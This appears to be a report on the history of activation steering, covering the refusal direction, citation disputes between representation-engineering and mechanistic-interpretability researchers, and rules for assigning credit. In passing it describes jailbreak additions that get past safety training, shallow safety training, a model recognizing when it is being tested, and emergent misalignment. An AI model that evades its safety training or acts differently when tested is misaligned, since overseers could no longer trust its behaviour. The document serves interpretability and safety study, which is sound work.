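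Image researchers were also using the difference of means by then. In 2016, Tom White computed a "smile vector" for an image generator by subtracting the average for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones. Women smiled more often than men in his photographs, so adding the vector also made faces look less masculine. He fixed this by balancing the examples. A decade later, the lie detectors that turned out to track obedience had the same kind of flaw.

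In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues addressed the question of whether a network uses a concept that a probe can find in it. They trained a linear classifier to separate an image network's activations on, say, striped pictures from its activations on random ones. The direction at right angles to the dividing line is the concept activation vector, v. They then calculated how a small step along v would change the network's score for a class such as "zebra":

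sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the activation, h(a) is the zebra score, and ∇h(a) lists how quickly the score changes with each number in a. If ∇h(a) is (0.5, 0.1) and v is (1, 0), the sensitivity is 0.5, so a step of 0.1 towards stripes raises the zebra score by about 0.05. A sensitivity of zero would mean the network represents stripes but doesn't use them, at least locally, to recognise that zebra.

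Nishant Subramani and colleagues brought steering vectors to language models in 2022. They started with a vector of random numbers and optimised it until adding it made GPT-2 small write a chosen sentence. They could also change a sentence from negative to positive by adding and subtracting these vectors. But each vector needed its own optimisation, which made experiments slow.

### Activation addition and the first dispute

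In May 2023, Alex Turner and four colleagues published a forum post on steering GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, activation addition, needed no optimisation. They ran the model on the word "Love" and again on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and multiplied the resulting vector by five. Then they gave the model the prompt "I hate you because" and added the vector to its activations just before the sixth layer. The unsteered model called the reader a coward, while the steered one wrote "you're a wonderful person".

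Most of the examples in "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" are the best of three attempts. The post also reports a broader test, in which a "wedding" vector made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and no worse at predicting unrelated ones. Some vectors failed, and an hour of trying did not turn up one that made the model write in French. A reader soon got a smaller model to write something resembling French using a different method.

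Readers were enthusiastic about the post, and one called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Hendrycks asked for a more thorough account of earlier work. He had looked for a comparison with task arithmetic, a method from December 2022 that calculates how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and adds that change to a model. He eventually found one sentence about it in a footnote.

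Turner replied that Hendrycks had misread the post. An ambiguous formatting break made the review of earlier work seem to end after two papers, but it cited 14, some in footnotes. Turner and his colleagues fixed the break, moved the footnotes into the text and expanded the comparison. They wrote that task arithmetic changes weights and requires fine-tuning, whereas activation addition changes activations and requires only a few runs of the model.

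Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who posts as jsteinhardt, gave the most careful assessment. He had ties to both approaches, having supervised Hendrycks's doctorate and co-written the study of the name circuit in GPT-2 small. He praised the post as more thorough than nearly everything else on the forum and thought Hendrycks had focused too much on one paper. But he agreed with Hendrycks's underlying complaint. He thought the post adapted "some well-explored ideas" and that its phrase "a new way of interacting with LLMs" could mislead readers who did not know the research on images.

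Steinhardt regarded the choice between weights and activations, and between images and text, as variations on one idea. He said the same of the choice between learning a direction and averaging, since averaging is more or less one step of learning. The honesty example from the start of this report shows why. Logistic regression begins with a direction of (0, 0), which gives every statement a 50% chance of being honest. Its first correction adds half of each honest activation and subtracts half of each dishonest one:

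½(2, 1) + ½(4, 1) − ½(1, 1) − ½(1, 3) = (2, −1)

That is exactly the difference of means. But later training steps matter in practice, since fully trained classifiers have given worse steering directions than a difference of means.

So the idea was old, as Steinhardt said, but Turner was right that a version needing little compute was worth having. Panickssery and colleagues soon averaged Turner's activation differences over many examples to produce contrastive activation addition. In their own paper that October, Zou and colleagues cited activation addition as earlier work and said they were going beyond it by reading concepts as well as controlling them and by training the changes into the weights.

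Yonatan Belinkov, who studies language models at the Technion in Israel, then made the same complaint about the paper by Zou and colleagues. He welcomed it as important but wrote that it failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. In the version now online, they cite Mikolov, Bolukbasi, Kim and one of Belinkov's papers. Yet they also claim in the introduction that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". That claim is hard to reconcile with ten years of research on directions in representation spaces, so Belinkov's criticism seems fair at least on that point.

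### The refusal direction and the second dispute

In April 2024, Andy Arditi, Nanda and colleagues reported on the same forum that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. Their formal paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), tested 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The result is interesting because refusal looks like a complicated judgement, and worrying because it suggests that safety training can be shallow. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since argued that a single direction does not fully explain refusal.

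Zou and Hendrycks responded that section 6.2 of the 2023 paper had already shown this. They wrote that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments would generally count as plagiarism or citation misconduct, but that the norms for a blog post are weaker. They also said the leaders of the new project had discussed the 2023 paper with them months before.

In section 6.2, Zou and colleagues extracted a direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions in Vicuna-13B. The direction separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. They then added text designed to get around the model's safety training. One addition worked about half the time and another nearly always, but the direction's accuracy stayed above 90%. They concluded that the model still recognised the instructions as harmful and complied for some other reason.

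Strengthening the direction also made the model more cautious. The unmodified model rejected 65% of harmful instructions under the first attack and 16% under the second. Strengthening the direction only on inputs where it was already present led the model to reject most harmful instructions in every condition and still answer harmless ones.

Arditi denied that his group had repeated this work. He said they had drawn inspiration from the 2023 paper and read section 6.2 carefully before writing. He interpreted the direction in that section as representing harmfulness rather than refusal, because it stays strong when the model complies. His group's direction, by contrast, weakened under one kind of attack just before the model began its reply, as a refusal direction should.

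Zou and Hendrycks answered that making a model refuse more already shows that one direction can control refusal. They also pointed to another demonstration in the code released with their paper. Arditi had not known about it, and noted that it covered one prompt on one model.

Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Panickssery, also thought the work was new. As far as she could tell, her 2023 forum post was the earliest on steering refusal in chat models, and the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues cites it. She argued that Arditi's group had tested more models, compared variants of the method more thoroughly, and done less damage to the models' other abilities. Zou and Hendrycks replied that they too had used several models and kept the output coherent. Rimsky said at the time that she was not in the research group, but the formal paper lists her as an author and credits her with first proposing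 a linear refusal direction, so she, like Hendrycks, had an interest in the outcome.

The two groups settled the citation question fairly quickly. Arditi apologised for omitting a review of earlier work, added one, and removed a section that told readers how to cite the post. Nanda agreed publicly that the 2023 paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it. Hendrycks wrote that fair coverage would resolve the matter, and that leaving out the citation was not a big deal if people treat forum posts as rough drafts. The formal paper cites Zou and colleagues among earlier work on extracting directions from contrasting inputs.

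Both groups compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, so their methods were close, but their findings differed. Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of evidence, and section 6.2 of their paper reports two of them, correlation and manipulation, for a direction that tracks harm. Arditi's group added evidence from many models that a direction was necessary for refusal. They owed the earlier paper a citation from the start, but their result was new.

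### What "mechanistic" means

Zou and colleagues would count the refusal direction as representation engineering, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list the paper about it among works of mechanistic interpretability. Both classifications are defensible, because researchers use "mechanistic" in at least four ways:

1. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside the network that help turn inputs into outputs.
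2. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals counts, including its activations.
3. In the narrow cultural sense, the word covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A steering experiment can qualify under the first definition because it changes an activation and measures the effect. A probe qualifies only if someone also tests whether the model uses what the probe detects. Some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude induction heads, one of the field's standard examples, because they account for only part of the path.

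The cultural senses of "mechanistic" grew out of the field's history. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which dominated research on image networks and had begun to look unreliable. When his followers moved to language models around 2021, other researchers there were already using probes, attention maps and interventions on neurons. The two groups then differed mainly in culture. The newcomers often came from outside the discipline because they worried about catastrophic risk, and they published on forums that many established researchers did not read. In a 2022 guide, Nanda described the field as distinctive in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper he credited with inventing it.

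Money and prestige then spread the label "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that charities linked to effective altruism had given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and that many established researchers adopted the term to take part in the conversation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that people now often classify probing as mechanistic, although probing is older than the field.

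Some theorists have tried to reverse this. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a definition based on causal explanations of the whole process, which explicitly separates the field from research on concepts. But *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026) applies the word "mechanistic" to measuring whether refusals due to ignorance and refusals due to danger share a direction, which is top-down research under the sorting rule used here.

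Confusion about what counts as mechanistic interpretability distorts the argument on both sides. Hendrycks and Hiscott count the failure of saliency maps against it, although Olah coined the term partly to exclude saliency maps. Defenders can count steering and probes as its successes, but Zou and colleagues write that their field "is not applied mechanistic interpretability", just as biology isn't applied chemistry, though they allow for some overlap. Saphra and Wiegreffe use Belinkov's complaint as an example of friction between established researchers and the mechanistic community. On their account, the paper that founded representation engineering is close to that community.

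### Four rules for credit

People often disagree about credit because they apply different rules to the same facts. One rule gives credit to whoever first made the method or result public. A second assigns it by unit of analysis, according to whether the researchers worked with a chosen concept or with parts of the network. A third gives it to the field that trained, funded or employed the researchers. A fourth, counterfactual rule credits a line of research with what would not have happened, or would have happened much later, without it.

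The table applies these rules to the refusal direction, Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognizing tests, and the directions that control emergent misalignment.

| Rule | Refusal direction | Sonnet 4.5 steering test | Emergent-misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | Top-down. Rimsky steered refusal in 2023, and Zou and colleagues published a harmfulness direction that year. Arditi and his co-authors showed the dependence on one direction in 2024. | Shared. Vectors from prompt pairs go back to activation addition, and the other vectors come from research on sparse autoencoders. | Close to a tie. Both groups published in mid-2025. |
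| Unit of analysis | Top-down. The researchers chose refusal and compared examples. | Mixed. Ten directions were SAE features and four came from prompt pairs. | Mixed. Soligo and colleagues used a difference of means, and OpenAI's researchers used an SAE feature. |
| Research community | Mechanistic interpretability. Nanda supervised the work. | Mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's researchers did the work. | Mostly mechanistic interpretability. Nanda co-wrote the paper by Soligo and colleagues. |
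| What would not have happened otherwise | Probably little for long. Three groups were working on similar ideas. | The steering could have gone ahead with either kind of direction. The list of what training had changed depended on the SAE. | Either method could have given some control. The SAE suggested the explanation in terms of a character. |

The refusal direction is the clearest case in which the choice of criterion changes which approach gets the credit. It is a success for the top-down approach if judged by the unit of analysis, but for mechanistic interpretability if judged by community, because the researchers came through an AI safety training programme and Nanda was their main supervisor. Judging by first publication also favours the top-down approach, but gives part of the credit to Rimsky, whom neither side of the original argument had put forward.

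Credit for the Sonnet 4.5 test goes entirely to mechanistic interpretability if we assign it by research community, but is split between the two approaches if we assign it by unit of analysis. The same is true of the emergent-misalignment work, except that neither approach gets credit for the original discovery, which Betley and colleagues made by fine-tuning a model and asking it questions.

Circuit analysis in the strict sense gets little credit under any of the four rules, because none of these results required tracing a circuit. The conclusion reverses only if representation engineering is compared with the much larger field whose researchers call their work mechanistic. SAE features count as bottom-up, but in these cases the researchers used them one at a time as directions.

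Which rule to use depends on the decision. First publication is the right rule for citations, which were the main subject of both disputes. A safety team that needs a tool should look at the unit of analysis, because it describes what the team would have to do. A funder needs the counterfactual rule. Hendrycks and Hiscott want fewer resources for mechanistic interpretability, but if funders had cut support for the whole community in 2023, they might have lost the refusal work, which was top-down. Funders could also have supported the same people on condition that they worked on concept directions. The community's successes therefore don't show that circuit analysis deserves the money, but they are a reason not to cut a project's funding just because it is labeled mechanistic interpretability.

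The history of the refusal project supports both readings. Arditi and his colleagues began by looking for the attention heads responsible for refusal in a Llama 2 model. They found heads that could trigger a refusal, but Arditi reported that the model still refused without them, so other pathways had to exist. A critic of circuit analysis could say that the bottom-up method failed and the top-down one worked. A defender could reply that the attempt taught the researchers that the model spreads refusal over many parts, which led them to look for what those parts had in common. The public record isn't enough to determine which account is right. The other groups' progress suggests that someone would have found a refusal direction fairly soon even without a study of attention heads.

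### Whether steering needed the theory

Circuit analysts might still deserve credit for ideas such as the linear representation hypothesis and superposition, in which a model stores many concepts in overlapping directions.

Steering depends on models representing concepts at least roughly as linear directions, but researchers did not need circuit analysis to suggest that they do. Mikolov's word vectors had already made the idea plausible in 2013, and White's smile vector worked without any agreed account of why. Turner and his colleagues mostly used their steering results as evidence that GPT-2-XL represents concepts linearly, rather than starting from that idea. They called the existing explanations vague and warned that their "wedding" vector did not prove that the model has a wedding direction of its own.

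Bottom-up research did help Turner's team in a more practical way. They described their method as adding vectors to the residual stream, which Anthropic's circuit researchers had made central to the analysis of transformers. They also recorded activations with TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for mechanistic interpretability. These saved effort but weren't essential, because Subramani's team had steered GPT-2 small a year earlier, and Turner's team had already steered a small maze-solving network that was not a transformer.

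Superposition came too late to inspire the early work, since Anthropic's main paper on it appeared in 2022, but it offers an explanation of why steering can be selective. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. GPT-2-XL's activations have 1,600 numbers, so the overlap is about 1/40, and a push of 40 units along one direction would change the reading along an unrelated one by only about 1 unit. The model could therefore store many overlapping concepts, and a researcher could still change one without greatly disturbing most of the others.

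Real concepts are not random, however. Smiling and femininity overlapped in White's data, and he could not have predicted by how much from the theory alone. The theory also does not identify which direction to use, how strongly to apply it, or which later layers will respond. Researchers found those answers by trying different settings. Zou and colleagues cite superposition research mainly to explain why single neurons are poor units of study.

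The theory had much more influence on sparse autoencoders. Researchers developed them for language models largely to separate the overlapping concepts that superposition predicts, although Saphra and Wiegreffe note that language researchers had already used sparse codes for years. The theory therefore deserves part of any credit that sparse autoencoders earn for the Sonnet 4.5 test.
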